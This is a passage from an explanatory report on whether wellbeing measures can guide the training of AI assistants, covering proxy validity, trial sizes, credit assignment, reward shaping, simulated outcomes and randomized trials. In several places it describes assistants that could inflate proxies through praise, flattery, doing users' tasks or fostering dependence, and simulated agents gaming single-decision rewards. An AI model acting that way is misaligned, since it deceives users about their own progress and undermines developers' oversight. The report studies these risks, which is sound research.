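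Few of the earlier studies had both excluded people with life-threatening illness and adjusted for how healthy the rest felt. Liu and colleagues argue that any link with survival is likely to be spurious without such precautions. But, as with neuroticism in the Swedish twins, adjustment can also remove a real effect, for example if unhappiness had led some women to smoke. The researchers found that adjusting for most habits made little difference to the estimate, though adjusting for smoking made more. Years of unhappiness may also have damaged some women's health before they answered the question at 59, which is harder to rule out. In a commentary reported by the University of Oxford, Philipe de Souto Barreto and Yves Rolland called for randomised trials.

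The result removes most of the reason to expect that happiness will lengthen life, which weakens one argument for using it as a proxy but does not rule it out. A woman who is cheerful for ten years and dies at 70 has had a better decade than a miserable woman who dies at the same age. On a hedonic theory, her happiness is already part of what a developer wants to improve.

### Purpose, needs and loneliness

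Researchers have also linked loneliness and a weak sense of purpose to earlier death, in some cases over a decade or more. The associations are modest, and illness is again an obvious alternative explanation. A painful chronic disease may make someone lonelier and weaken her sense of purpose, because she sees fewer friends and has to give up the work that gave her life direction. Adjusting for diagnoses may not be enough, since in the Million Women Study treatment for common illnesses explained much less of the difference in deaths than the women's own ratings of their health did.

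The evidence on need satisfaction mostly covers shorter periods. Much of it comes from people who report how well their needs are met and their wellbeing at the same time, or in diaries kept for days or weeks. The Million Women Study also measured something close to autonomy by asking the women how often they felt in control. Among those in good health, feeling out of control did not predict a higher death rate over the ten years. Control isn't the same as autonomy, though, since a woman can feel in control of a life that her husband chose for her.

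These measures also overlap. In the 1946 cohort, scores on the Warwick-Edinburgh scale, which covers autonomy, competence and relationships as well as good feelings, correlated at 0.55 with life satisfaction. Both correlated at about −0.5 with symptoms of anxiety and depression. People going through a bad period will probably give low ratings on almost any question about their lives, so a third or fourth questionnaire may add less information than developers expect.

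Each measure also misses something different. A man who spends every evening on a conspiracy forum may be sure of his purpose in life. A student can feel competent because an AI assistant solved the problem for her. Loneliness can fall because someone has made friends or because a chatbot has made it easier to do without them, and the two causes may lead to very different lives ten years later.

### Gains that fade

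People often feel better after a change in their lives and then drift back towards how they felt before, which psychologists call adaptation. Adaptation is neither universal nor complete, and people generally seem to adapt more fully to getting married than to long unemployment or serious disability.

Layard and colleagues' data contain a possible example. People who had a partner at age 34 were more satisfied with their lives (coefficient 0.12), but gaining or losing a partner between ages 26 and 34 was almost unrelated to changes in satisfaction (0.01). Changes in emotional health had a clearer link (0.11). People may have adapted to finding or losing a partner within a few years, or satisfied people may be more likely to find partners in the first place. The data are consistent with both explanations.

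Adaptation makes an early measurement a poor guide to the total benefit. If one version of an assistant raises users' mood by 0.4 SD but the gain halves every month, and a second version raises it by 0.1 SD and the gain lasts, an early measurement would favor the first version even though the second eventually produces the larger total benefit.

| Time since the change | First version | Second version |
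|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.34 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Two months | 0.10 SD | 0.10 SD |
| Six months | 0.01 SD | 0.10 SD |

One version of a model might raise users' mood by 0.4 SD, with the gain halving every month, while a second raises it by 0.1 SD for five years. A developer who measured mood after a week would choose the first. Over five years, though, the second gives users about ten times as much benefit, 6 SD-months (0.1 × 60) against about 0.6 (0.4 / ln 2). To find this out, the developer has to measure mood at least twice, far enough apart to see how quickly the gain fades.

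The same problem can make useful help look harmful. An assistant that asks a student to attempt each problem before it explains the answer may annoy him for the first few weeks. He will probably get over the annoyance and may retain the algebra he learned. Measuring his mood after a week would count against this assistant and tend to favour one that simply gave him the answers.

A life satisfaction question can't distinguish a benefit that has worn off from one that a person has come to take for granted, because people's standards sometimes change more than their feelings do. A year after a man gets a hearing aid, his score may be back where it started because he now compares himself with people who hear well, even though he can still follow what his grandchildren say. An objective list theorist would count that as a lasting gain, whereas a hedonist would want to know whether he still enjoys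 it.

Mood is probably the measure most prone to fade, because it responds to whatever has just happened. Answers about general happiness are steadier. In the Million Women Study, about 10,000 women answered the question again a year later. Of those who had first said they were happy most of the time, only 2% now counted as unhappy, and only 5% of those first counted as unhappy now said they were happy most of the time. Stable circumstances, temperament, or a tendency to recover from both good and bad events may explain part of this. As with flow, this stability helps with forecasting but leaves an assistant less room to improve the outcome.

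### Whether an answer means the same thing everywhere

Most of the long studies come from Britain, the United States and Scandinavia, while people use AI assistants all over the world. The Global Flourishing Study shows how much answers vary between countries. VanderWeele and colleagues averaged answers to ten questions about happiness, health, meaning, character and relationships. Indonesia had the highest national average, at 8.47 out of 10, and Japan had the lowest, at 5.93. Nigeria (7.82) and Kenya (7.77) scored well above the United States (7.18) and the United Kingdom (6.88).

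People in Indonesia may be flourishing much more than people in Japan, but they may also use the scale differently. One of the ten statements is "I always act to promote good in all circumstances", and people who value modesty may hesitate to agree with it however well they behave. During the survey's preparation, interviewers asked 116 people in 22 countries to explain five of its questions in their own words. The interpretations had a lot in common, but Egyptian participants explained a question about giving up happiness now for more later in such different ways that the researchers couldn't find a shared interpretation. Most countries had only about five participants, so the Egyptian answers suggest a possible problem with the question but are weak evidence about Egyptians in general.

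Statisticians test for such differences with a model in which a person's answer R depends on her true wellbeing W:

R = a + b × W + error.

If a and b are the same in every country, equally well-off people will give the same answers on average. Statisticians call this measurement invariance. If a differs, people in one country give higher answers at every level of wellbeing, so comparing national averages is misleading. If b differs, comparing changes is misleading too. A real improvement of 0.5 points would show up as 0.6 where b is 1.2 and as 0.4 where b is 0.8.

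*Evaluating measurement (non)-invariance of the Secure Flourishing Index*, a preprint, tested this on the survey's second wave of 124,993 people, using the ten questions and two more about financial security. The twelve questions grouped into the same six areas almost everywhere, which suggests that people in different countries understand them in broadly similar ways. But for every question, at least one feature of the statistical model differed in at least one country. For five questions, the baseline also shifted with age, so even comparing younger and older users within one country needs care.

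These differences can produce false trends. If half of an assistant's users are in Indonesia and half in Japan, and each group's average matches its country's, the overall average is 7.20. If Indonesia's share then grows to 60%, the average rises to 7.45 even though nobody's life has changed. A developer can avoid this by randomly assigning users within each country to versions of the assistant and comparing users only with others in the same country. But if b varies between countries, the developer still can't tell where users benefit most. The link with later wellbeing may also vary, and finding out will take decades of follow-up outside Europe and North America.

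### A shift after one conversation

Laukkonen and colleagues propose using immediate shifts in autonomy, competence and relatedness as proxies, which would be much faster to measure than anything in the cohort studies. The theory behind the proposal is sensible. If people need these three things throughout their lives, an assistant that repeatedly leaves them feeling more capable and more free may well be good for them. But Laukkonen and colleagues support the proposal only by citing Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's work on self-determination theory, and give no data on whether a shift after a conversation predicts anything later. They also argue that researchers must look beyond transient emotional states, and a brief feeling of competence may be just as transient.

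Most research on need satisfaction asks people how their lives are going in general, or how their day went. People who usually feel competent may have better lives for many reasons, including secure jobs and good health, and a conversation that makes someone feel competent for ten minutes doesn't provide these. To justify using need satisfaction as a proxy, researchers would first have to show that the assistant changes it, by randomly assigning people to different versions and asking the same questions before and after, and then show that the change lasts.

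Frequent use could easily lead researchers to mistake a short-lived effect for lasting growth. Suppose each conversation raises a user's sense of competence by 0.3 SD, and the effect halves every day. A week after a single conversation, less than 1% of it is left. But if she talks to the assistant every day, each new boost adds to what remains of the earlier ones. Eventually, she will be about 0.3 SD above her usual level just before each conversation and 0.6 SD above it just after. Surveys would show a sustained improvement for as long as she kept using the assistant, but almost all of it would disappear within a week of stopping. To distinguish this from lasting growth, researchers would have to measure people after a break from the assistant.

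They would also need to compare people's feelings with what those people can do. To check competence, they could give a person a similar task to do alone some weeks later, as with the programmer in flow. For autonomy, they could check whether the person still agrees with a decision after having time to think about it, and for connection, whether the person has been in touch with other people. If the feeling rises but none of these improves, the shift is probably a reaction to the conversation.

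The last step is to link the shifts that an assistant causes to wellbeing years later, but the effect of a single conversation is too small for this. If 5% of a 0.3 SD shift remained after three months, the lasting effect would be 0.015 SD, and a trial would need about 70,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It would be better to assign each person one version of the assistant for months, so that the effects of many conversations could add up. Researchers would then have to repeat this with different kinds of changes to the assistant and check whether the versions that produced larger immediate shifts also produced better lives. Until someone does this, a rise in felt autonomy or competence is reasonable to look for but only weak evidence that an assistant improves lives.

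### The seven measures side by side

The measures that respond fastest are generally the easiest to inflate without improving the person's life. Praise can improve someone's mood or make her feel competent within a minute, but it rarely changes how she judges her life as a whole. The Hume Initiative therefore suggests pairing occasional questions about life satisfaction with more frequent measures of emotion. This helps only if developers track life satisfaction long enough to detect a change, and give it more weight when the two measures disagree. The initiative also recommends using several measures at once, so that developers can see whether raising one lowers another.

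In the table, the ratings for ease of inflation are judgments based on what each questionnaire asks.

| Measure | Time needed to measure | Longest validation | Causal evidence | Ease of inflating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship quality | About a minute, repeated every few months | About 30 years for a stable marriage; mostly two to five years for marital quality and health | Two large trials of couple programmes, one with small gains in relationships and mood | Moderate: take the user's side, or leave out people whose relationships ended |
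| Flow | At least a week of prompts | About four years, for depression | Comparison of identical twins, but no long trial | High: any absorbing activity counts, including gambling |
| Life satisfaction | About a minute, but slow to change | As an outcome, from childhood to age 34 and from adolescence to the early sixties | Weak: the long studies are observational and treat it as the outcome | Low in one conversation |
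| Everyday mood | Days of prompts, or seconds for a general question | Eight years from emotional health to life satisfaction; ten years from happiness to mortality | Weak: no link between happiness and mortality after adjustment for health | High: praise and entertainment |
| Need satisfaction | A few minutes | Mostly days to months; ten years for feeling in control, with no link to mortality | Weak for long-run outcomes | High: praise the user, or do the task for her |
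| Purpose in life | About a minute | A decade or more, for survival | Weak: illness may explain the link | Moderate: flatter the user's plans |
| Loneliness | About a minute | A decade or more, for survival | Weak: illness may explain the link | Moderate: replace other people's company |

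## Turning a slow measure into a training signal

It takes a minute to ask someone how lonely she feels, but to find out whether one version of an assistant leaves people less lonely than another, a developer needs thousands of users and enough time for their loneliness to change. RLHF uses tens of thousands of quick comparisons between answers. So even with a fully validated proxy, a developer would need a way to turn a few late results into feedback on individual answers.

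### How many people one comparison takes

In the simplest trial, a developer assigns users at random to two versions of an assistant and compares their average wellbeing at the end. With the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations requires about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people for each version.

| True difference | People per version |
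|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 |
| 0.05 SD | 6,300 |
| 0.02 SD | 39,000 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 |

The smaller differences are the realistic ones. Even the better of the two large couple programmes improved relationships by only about 0.1 SD, and two versions of the same assistant will usually differ by less than that.

These figures assume that everyone answers the final questionnaire. If only 60% do, a trial designed to detect a difference of 0.05 SD needs about 10,500 people per version at the start. Dropout can also bias the result, for example if the loneliest users of one version stop replying. Asking the same question at the start reduces the required sample. If first and last answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts it to 51% (1 − 0.7²), or about 3,200 people per version before allowing for dropout.

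A company with hundreds of millions of users can find enough people for a trial, but it still has to wait for the long-run outcomes. Anthropic published the system card for its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and 9to5Mac reported the release of an upgrade, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) already gives results for Fable 5.2. If a new version arrives every three months, a two-year trial will produce results for a model that is eight versions old. Those results could still help calibrate a surrogate index, but they would come too late to improve the model that people had used.

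The trial also compares only two whole models. They may differ in how readily they praise people, how many questions they ask and how often they suggest calling a friend, and the result doesn't show which of these differences mattered. The developer could instead switch twenty such behaviors on or off independently for each user and estimate the effect of each one from the same group of people. But if a total difference of 0.05 SD were the sum of twenty equal effects, each would be 0.0025 SD. Detecting one of them would take about 2.5 million people with the behavior switched on and as many with it off.

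### Which conversation made the difference

Training adjusts a model according to how good particular answers were, so it needs finer detail than a long-run wellbeing score provides. Working out how much each answer contributed to that score is called the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as more months pass between the answer and the measurement.

Take a woman who has 300 conversations with an assistant in a year, and suppose that each one shifts her wellbeing at the end of the year by a random amount, typically 0.01 SD up or down. If this is true of every user, the conversations together account for

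300 × 0.01² = 0.03,

or 3% of the variation in wellbeing between users. Work, health, family and luck account for the rest. The effect of any single conversation then correlates with the outcome at only 0.01. A developer who took one conversation from each of two users, and assumed that the better conversation belonged to the user who had the better year, would be right 50.3% of the time.

The crudest solution is to give every answer in the year the same credit for how the year ended. With an enormous number of users, this would average out luck, but it wouldn't remove bias. People often ask for more help when their lives are going badly, so answers about bereavement or divorce would tend to precede low wellbeing scores, however good the answers were. A reward model trained on this data would give those answers low scores because of their subject. To avoid this, the developer has to randomly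 vary the answers it gives to people who ask for similar help.

Another idea is to have a language model read the whole history and judge which of its answers mattered. The closest evidence comes from a business simulation and is discouraging. Bansal and colleagues at the company Oro AI had models do the buying for a simulated fresh-produce wholesaler for 90 days. They examined 323 runs, by nine leading models, in which restaurants that received incomplete deliveries ordered less in the following weeks. The models wrote down the connection between their own shortfalls and the falling orders in 69 runs, and in only 12 of those did they also protect every restaurant from further shortfalls within three days. They may have noticed the connection more often than they recorded it. But their task was probably easier than working out why a user's marriage improved, because they could query detailed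 business records and the simulator followed fixed rules, while an assistant would have only what one partner chose to mention.

It would also have to keep track of time. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper led by Google researchers, compares a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times in one conversation with one who mentions them once a week for ten weeks. The first may be exploring the subject, while the second may be getting into serious difficulty. Both could produce the same amount of text, and the paper cites evidence that language models are poor at reasoning about how much time has passed. It also points out that people's goals change over months. A man who asked for help saving his marriage in January may want help ending it in June, and a score based on his January goal would count the later help as a failure.

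### Scoring single answers

Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal that take longer-term outcomes into account, and rank them by cost. The cheapest is a marker, a feature of a single answer that psychologists have linked to wellbeing. A grader might check whether an answer helps the user live with ambiguity instead of resolving it too early, invites him to consider another person's perspective, or offers emotional support without endorsing everything he believes.

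Anderson and colleagues illustrate what a marker could add with the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. The comforting reply, that the other person is probably just busy, may be true and is fine to give once. Repeated over several weeks, though, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and a rater who sees one answer at a time has no reason to object. A grader using the markers could give a higher score to a reply that admitted the uncertainty and asked what the user would do if nothing changed, and training could use that score immediately.

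The saving depends on the marker being related to wellbeing, and Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to validate markers against outcomes that matter. Even a decent marker may say little about the distant target. Suppose that a marker correlates at 0.3 with relationship quality three months later, and that relationship quality correlates at 0.3 with long-run wellbeing. In a simple linear chain, where the marker is related to wellbeing only through relationship quality, the correlations multiply:

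0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

The marker then accounts for less than 1% of the variation in long-run wellbeing. If two users receive answers with different marker scores, the user with the higher-scoring answer has the better long-run outcome about 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the proxy itself and 50% for chance.

A signal that is right 53% of the time can still be useful if a developer applies it to millions of answers and the errors are random. The larger difficulty is that even 0.09 relies on the assumption of a simple chain. If the marker and wellbeing can be related in other ways, the two correlations of 0.3 are compatible with any value in the range

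0.09 ± √((1 − 0.3²) × (1 − 0.3²)) = 0.09 ± 0.91,

which runs from −0.82 to +1.00. A marker can therefore predict a proxy that predicts wellbeing, and still go with lower wellbeing itself, as advice to be patient might for people in bad marriages. To rule this out, researchers have to measure the marker and the long-run outcome in the same people.

Before training a model on whole business quarters, Bansal and colleagues rewarded it for single decisions about restocking onions, which they could score immediately. The scores rose, but the value of the business after 90 days fell. Onions share trucks and cash with other produce, so an order that looked good by itself could be bad for the business. Conversations also compete with the rest of a person's life, and a marker that looks only at the answer can't account for that.

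Lehman tested a broader kind of marker in 2023, in the simulated grid of *Machine Love*, where an agent looks for squares that satisfy its needs. In one experiment, an algorithm redesigned the grid. When the algorithm optimised for engagement, engagement and flourishing (the average number of needs met) rose together at first, then diverged as it filled the grid with attractive squares that were slow to satisfy the need for belonging. When it optimised for flourishing directly, engagement rose as a side effect.

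The simulator's direct measure of flourishing isn't available for real people, so Lehman replaced it with the judgment of a language model, OpenAI's davinci-003. The model received a plain-English log of the agent's activities, such as "browsed social media for 280 minutes", and answered from the perspective of a thoughtful friend whether the person was growing and flourishing. Optimising the grid for a "yes" produced significantly more flourishing than either of his fixed grids had. But the model misjudged simulated users who had found a supportive creative community online, because from the outside they also seemed to spend all day on social media. It distinguished them from the other heavy users once it could ask them how they felt about what they were doing.

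These results are only partly encouraging, because Lehman again chose the rules and also wrote the labels that the model read, while language models simulated the users who answered its questions. The experiment shows that a language model can turn common beliefs about a good life into a score that an algorithm can optimise. Whether such a score would help real people depends on whether those beliefs are true of them and whether they answer as candidly as the simulated users did.

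### Predicting how a conversation will turn out

The next method takes more work because it requires data on real outcomes. Developers collect conversations with known outcomes and train a value model to predict the outcome from the conversation so far. If the prediction rises after one of the assistant's replies, they give that reply some credit immediately.

Potential-based reward shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999, is a way to add such credit without changing which behaviour is best. Let Φ(s) be the prediction when the conversation is in state s. When a reply moves the conversation from s to s′, the assistant receives an additional reward of

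F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a number no greater than 1 that determines how much later rewards count. The actual outcome still earns its own reward when it arrives, and Φ is zero once everything is over.

In the earlier example, a woman's partner seems to be hiding money. The developer gives a reward of 1 if the couple are on good terms after three months and 0 otherwise, and sets γ to 1. The value model's initial prediction is 0.5. In one conversation, the assistant asks what else might explain the money, which raises the prediction to 0.6, and then helps her write a calm message, which raises it to 0.8. In another, it agrees that she has been betrayed, which lowers the prediction to 0.4, and helps her write an angry message, which lowers it to 0.2. The couple are on good terms three months after the first conversation but not after the second, so the rewards are 1 and 0.

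| Conversation | First reply | Second reply | After three months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, outcome only | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Calm, with shaping | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.5 |
| Angry, outcome only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Angry, with shaping | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

With shaping, each reply gets its own feedback, so the model can learn from far fewer conversations. Shaping lowers both totals by 0.5, the initial prediction. Every later prediction is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The calm conversation therefore still scores exactly 1 more than the angry one.

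The same cancelling means that shaping can't repair a wrong target. Suppose that the woman's husband frightens her, and that the final reward is still whether the couple are on good terms. A developer who realises that this is a poor target might try to correct it by using a value model that predicts her long-run wellbeing perfectly. Replies that help her to leave safely would then earn extra reward as the predictions rose, but the last step would subtract all of it, and the total would again be the relationship outcome minus a constant. The highest-scoring assistant would still be the one that kept the couple on good terms. Anderson and colleagues note that shaping helps with credit assignment, but someone still has to specify the objective beforehand.

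Shaping doesn't remove the wait either, because the ranking of the two conversations comes from the reward in the third month. A developer who wants to update the model this week has to replace that reward with the value model's last prediction. The prediction then becomes the target, including its errors, and the guarantee about the best behaviour no longer applies to the real outcome. The value model is now in effect a surrogate, and it needs the same evidence as any other surrogate.

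The value model may also make systematic errors. People mention lawyers when a marriage is already failing, so in ordinary conversations these mentions probably precede low relationship scores. A value model trained on those conversations could lower its prediction whenever the assistant suggested legal advice, even if that advice was what the user most needed. As with shared credit, the remedy is to include conversations in which the developer randomly varied the assistant's replies.

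This approach is most developed in recommender systems. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for finding podcasts that Spotify listeners will return to over about two months. Waiting two months to judge each recommendation makes learning slow, but early listening predicts lasting habits imperfectly. The method predicts the two-month result from the listening so far and updates the prediction each day as more data arrives. On podcast data, it did better than either relying on the early figures or waiting for the full result. Engineers at Netflix and Google have also published methods for predicting long-term outcomes from earlier behaviour.

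Much of this success depends on conditions that assistants lack. Spotify can recommend the same podcast to thousands of people and learn from all of them, whereas an assistant writes a new answer almost every time. Spotify also records the long-term outcome automatically, because that outcome is more listening. An assistant's developer would have to ask users whether, for example, their marriage had improved, and many would not reply.

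### Simulating the future

Some researchers avoid the wait by having language models simulate what happens next. *RELATE-Sim* (Yue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared such simulations with what happened to real couples. The researchers turned each partner's questionnaire answers into a description of 200 to 300 words, and gave the two descriptions to two language-model agents. Another model, called the Scene Master, put the agents through turning points in a relationship, such as a conversation about exclusivity, a serious quarrel or a move to another city. At each turning point, it offered three or four possible actions, let one of the agents choose, and then estimated how committed the couple were.

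The researchers ran five simulations for each of 101 couples and used them to predict whether the couple would still be together two years later. The predictions were right for 65 couples, or 64.4%. Predictions from the personal descriptions alone were right for 49 couples, or 48.5%, which is no better than tossing a coin. The sample is small, so the true improvement could be anywhere from about 2 to 29 percentage points.

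Whether 64.4% is a good result depends on how many of the couples stayed together. If two thirds did, someone who always answered "together" would have been right more often. In a separate analysis of 71 couples, Yue and colleagues compared those whose relationship had advanced, for example from dating to marriage, with those whose relationship had stayed the same or ended. After simulation, the two groups' average commitment scores differed by 0.17 points on a five-point scale, which was more than the 0.06 before simulation but still very small. The questionnaires also came from research on substance use, so they left out much that matters in a relationship.

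To train an assistant, a developer would need, besides an accurate forecast, to simulate the same couple after two different pieces of advice. The difference between the simulated futures would have to match the difference the advice makes in real life. RELATE-Sim simulates only the two partners, with no assistant advising either of them, so its results don't show whether a simulation can do this. It also uses staying together as its outcome, which is the wrong target for the woman whose husband frightens her.

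Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), which Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses simulated consequences for training. In ordinary RLHF, a rater has to guess how well an answer will work, and a confident-sounding answer can influence that guess. In RLHS, the rater sees a plausible account of what followed before giving a rating. A rater who might have liked the angry message would first read a simulated account of the evening after the woman sent it. Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about matters such as shopping, where it is fairly easy to tell whether customers got what they wanted.

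RLHS addresses one weakness of immediate ratings, that people reward promises, but its simulated consequences are only as realistic as the model that generates them. If the simulator tends to predict that honest confrontations bring couples closer, training will favour advice to confront people, whether or not it works. Mitchell and colleagues warn that simulations of users become less realistic over longer periods and cannot reveal risks that are absent from the model's training data. The second limitation seems especially serious for the slow effects of assistants, because nobody has yet written about living with one for decades.

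### Comparing whole trajectories

The most demanding method compares whole series of conversations, including how each series turned out. Anderson and colleagues propose that training favor series that end in less regret or greater clarity over those that end with the user wishing he had understood sooner. The mathematics can be the same as in RLHF, except that the reward model gives one score to a whole series instead of to a single answer, so nobody has to decide which reply caused the outcome. But developers have to collect outcomes over weeks or months, and each pair of series yields only one comparison.

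Comparing two people's trajectories is also unfair if their lives were different to begin with. Bansal and colleagues could avoid this because their wholesaler was simulated. They restored the business to its exact state on a morning between day 60 and day 85, and let the model continue from there four times, with the same deliveries, customers and chance events. Any difference between the four results then came from the model's choices. A continuation received a reward of 1 if the business finished with more profit than in an earlier run from the same morning, and 0 otherwise.

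Even this nearly ideal arrangement produced little information. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on 16 starting points with four continuations each. At half of the starting points, the four continuations all succeeded or all failed, so the model learned nothing from them. On a business it had not seen before, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 a quarter, and the untrained one lost $5,984. Each was tested for only 12 quarters, so the true effect of training could plausibly be anything from a gain of $3,700 a quarter to a loss of $700. Training did make the model more consistent. It withdrew protection from customers once a quarter instead of almost six times.

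A second finding is that the yes-or-no reward worked better than rewarding profit in dollars. In the dollar version, a run that crashed scored about −$65,000. The algorithm judged each of the four continuations against the others, so a single crash made the other three look excellent, including some that had finished more than $3,000 behind the earlier run. This may be why the model's outputs grew longer and it crashed more often.

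A developer training on wellbeing would face the same choice with more at stake. If one user in a group of four has a breakdown and the developer gives it a very large negative score, mediocre conversations with the other three will earn a lot of credit by comparison. With a yes-or-no score, the breakdown counts the same as a slightly disappointing month. The developer could instead leave severe harms out of the average and set a separate limit on them. Anderson and colleagues similarly suggest distinct targets for qualities such as support and truthfulness, and explicit limits on failures such as manipulation.

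### Collecting the outcomes

Value models and trajectory comparisons both require data on what happened to people. BITE, a browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues built, collects such data by asking users. A language model first sorts each conversation into one of nine topics, including travel, job applications and relationships. The extension then monitors the user's email. When a message is on the same topic as a conversation and shares enough words with it, the extension shows the user the original exchange and prompts the user to rate it again.

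In the two-week test, the eight participants gave their second rating an average of 44 hours after the first. They lowered their rating of trust in 32 of the 71 conversations they rated twice, and raised it in eight. One participant had relied on ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy and repeated it to colleagues with complete confidence, until one of them told her that the employer had repealed the policy. An immediate rating could not have reflected this mistake. But of the five qualities that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change. With five independent tests, there is a 23% chance that at least one will reach significance by luck.

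Collecting enough ratings may be feasible. The participants each produced between four and five double ratings per week, so about 7,000 equally willing users could supply 30,000 in a week. Ordinary users would probably answer less often, because the participants were regular users of language models and were paid between $40 and $100.

A bigger problem is that 69% of the conversations BITE captured were about homework, and most of the rest were about shopping, productivity and travel. Relationships, careers and fitness came up much less often, although immediate and later judgments are most likely to differ on these subjects. An email can show that someone has booked a hotel, but there is no similar record when a couple start to trust each other again. To measure such outcomes, the software would have to ask users at fixed intervals, for much longer than two weeks. BITE also doesn't train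 a model on the ratings it collects.

An easier option is to estimate people's wellbeing from what they write. Mitchell and colleagues describe growing interest in models that infer a psychological score from a person's language instead of a questionnaire. This would allow a measurement after every conversation, including those with the many users who ignore surveys. But Mitchell and colleagues regard such estimates as weak approximations that work only in particular contexts, since a person who never mentions feeling low may still be depressed. The assistant also influences how its users write. If it teaches a man to describe his setbacks in the language of personal growth, his estimated wellbeing could rise without any change in his life.

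Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless want developers to turn long-term measurements into constraints or rewards for training. They claim that existing reinforcement learning methods for language models account only for immediate preferences. That claim is too strong if simulated outcomes count, because RLHS uses them and Bansal and colleagues trained a model on profits up to 30 simulated days later. But a developer can run the same month of a simulated business four times and measure its profit exactly. With real people, the developer sees each life only once, and many of the answers are missing. The developer therefore has to find enough similar users to whom the assistant gave different advice at random.

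## What trials of AI use show about short-term and later outcomes

Several research groups have randomly assigned people to different assistants, or to different kinds of conversation, and measured how they were doing up to four weeks later. Four weeks is short, but it is long enough to test the assumption behind training on immediate approval, that the assistant people like more at the time also does them more good.

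Because of confounding, the best evidence comes from differences between the randomly assigned groups, and not from differences between satisfied and dissatisfied users.

### Advice that people followed without benefiting

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a July 2025 trial in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants answered questionnaires before the conversation, just after it and two to three weeks later, and the researchers combined the answers into one wellbeing score. About 95% of participants returned for the last round.

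Of the participants who had discussed a problem, 75.6% later reported that they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. More than 60% followed the advice even when the stakes were high. But the people who had discussed a problem were no better off than the hobby group. Their wellbeing was 0.09 points lower just after the conversation, and by the follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, which is consistent with no difference.

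The immediate measurement misleadingly favoured the hobby chat over the advice. A developer who trained an assistant on people's mood at the end of a conversation might teach it to ask the woman with the secretive partner about her garden instead of advising her. When Luettgau and colleagues asked people at the follow-up whether the advice had made them feel better, the two groups gave similar answers. These answers agreed with the wellbeing scores, which gives some support to asking people again after a delay, as the BITE browser extension does.

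The same data show why satisfied users are a poor guide to whether advice works. Among people who had discussed a problem, those who followed the advice improved by 0.11 points more than those who didn't. This difference is not good evidence that the advice worked, because the gap between followers and non-followers was larger in the hobby group, at 0.17 points. People who act on suggestions may be more ready to make changes, whatever the suggestion.

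Short-term and later results agreed in one comparison. The researchers gave the model personal details about a random half of the people discussing problems. These people followed its advice slightly more often than the other half (77.7% against 73.6%), and their wellbeing was 0.05 points higher at the follow-up, but they were still no better off than the hobby group. Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have done better by talking to a friend or to nobody.

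### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated use. The researchers altered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make versions that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. The warmest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. Each of the 2,028 participants, all British adults, talked to one randomly assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

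After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less appealing and the relationship-avoiding ones more appealing than they had at first. At that rate, about 0.36 points per conversation, the gap would have disappeared after roughly eleven more conversations.

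Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, like those typically used in training, systematically overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour later. Early preferences did overestimate the size of the later preference, but a developer who asked only which kind of assistant people preferred would have got the same answer in the first week and the fourth.

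The ratings were a worse guide to wellbeing. After four weeks, the warm and cold groups did not differ detectably in emotional health (0.00 SD, margin of error −0.05 to +0.05) or social health (+0.04 SD, −0.02 to +0.10). These margins rule out all but small effects over a month. The warm versions did make people more attached. Participants who used them were sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points out of 100, and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across the whole trial, 23% of participants became more attached to the AI while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a warning sign of dependence.

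The researchers also randomly assigned participants to talk about either emotional and personal matters or British politics. People assigned to emotional topics found their conversations more likeable at first, by 3.9 points, but after four weeks their emotional health was slightly worse than that of people assigned to politics (−0.06 SD). This may be because the political conversations helped. People assigned to politics ended the month in better emotional health than a separate sample who had used the AI only once, while people assigned to emotional topics did not differ from that sample. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of use or a single conversation.

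Ratings of helpfulness matched the wellbeing results better than the other immediate ratings did. People did not rate the warm versions as more helpful than the cold ones, and wellbeing did not differ between them either. Over the month, people rated the emotional conversations about 4 points less helpful than the political ones, which matches the small difference in emotional health. Developers may therefore learn more by asking whether a conversation helped than by asking whether it was enjoyable, although this rests on only two comparisons.

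People's views of an assistant can change within a few days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a model on five consecutive days. Some used a model that remembered earlier conversations or knew their answers to a survey, and others used one that knew nothing about them. People's views of the model's competence and usefulness, and how close they felt to it, changed more with repeated use than with personalisation. The study had no group that didn't use AI, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day. Even so, ratings from a first conversation may no longer reflect people's views by the fifth.

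### Minutes of use and loneliness

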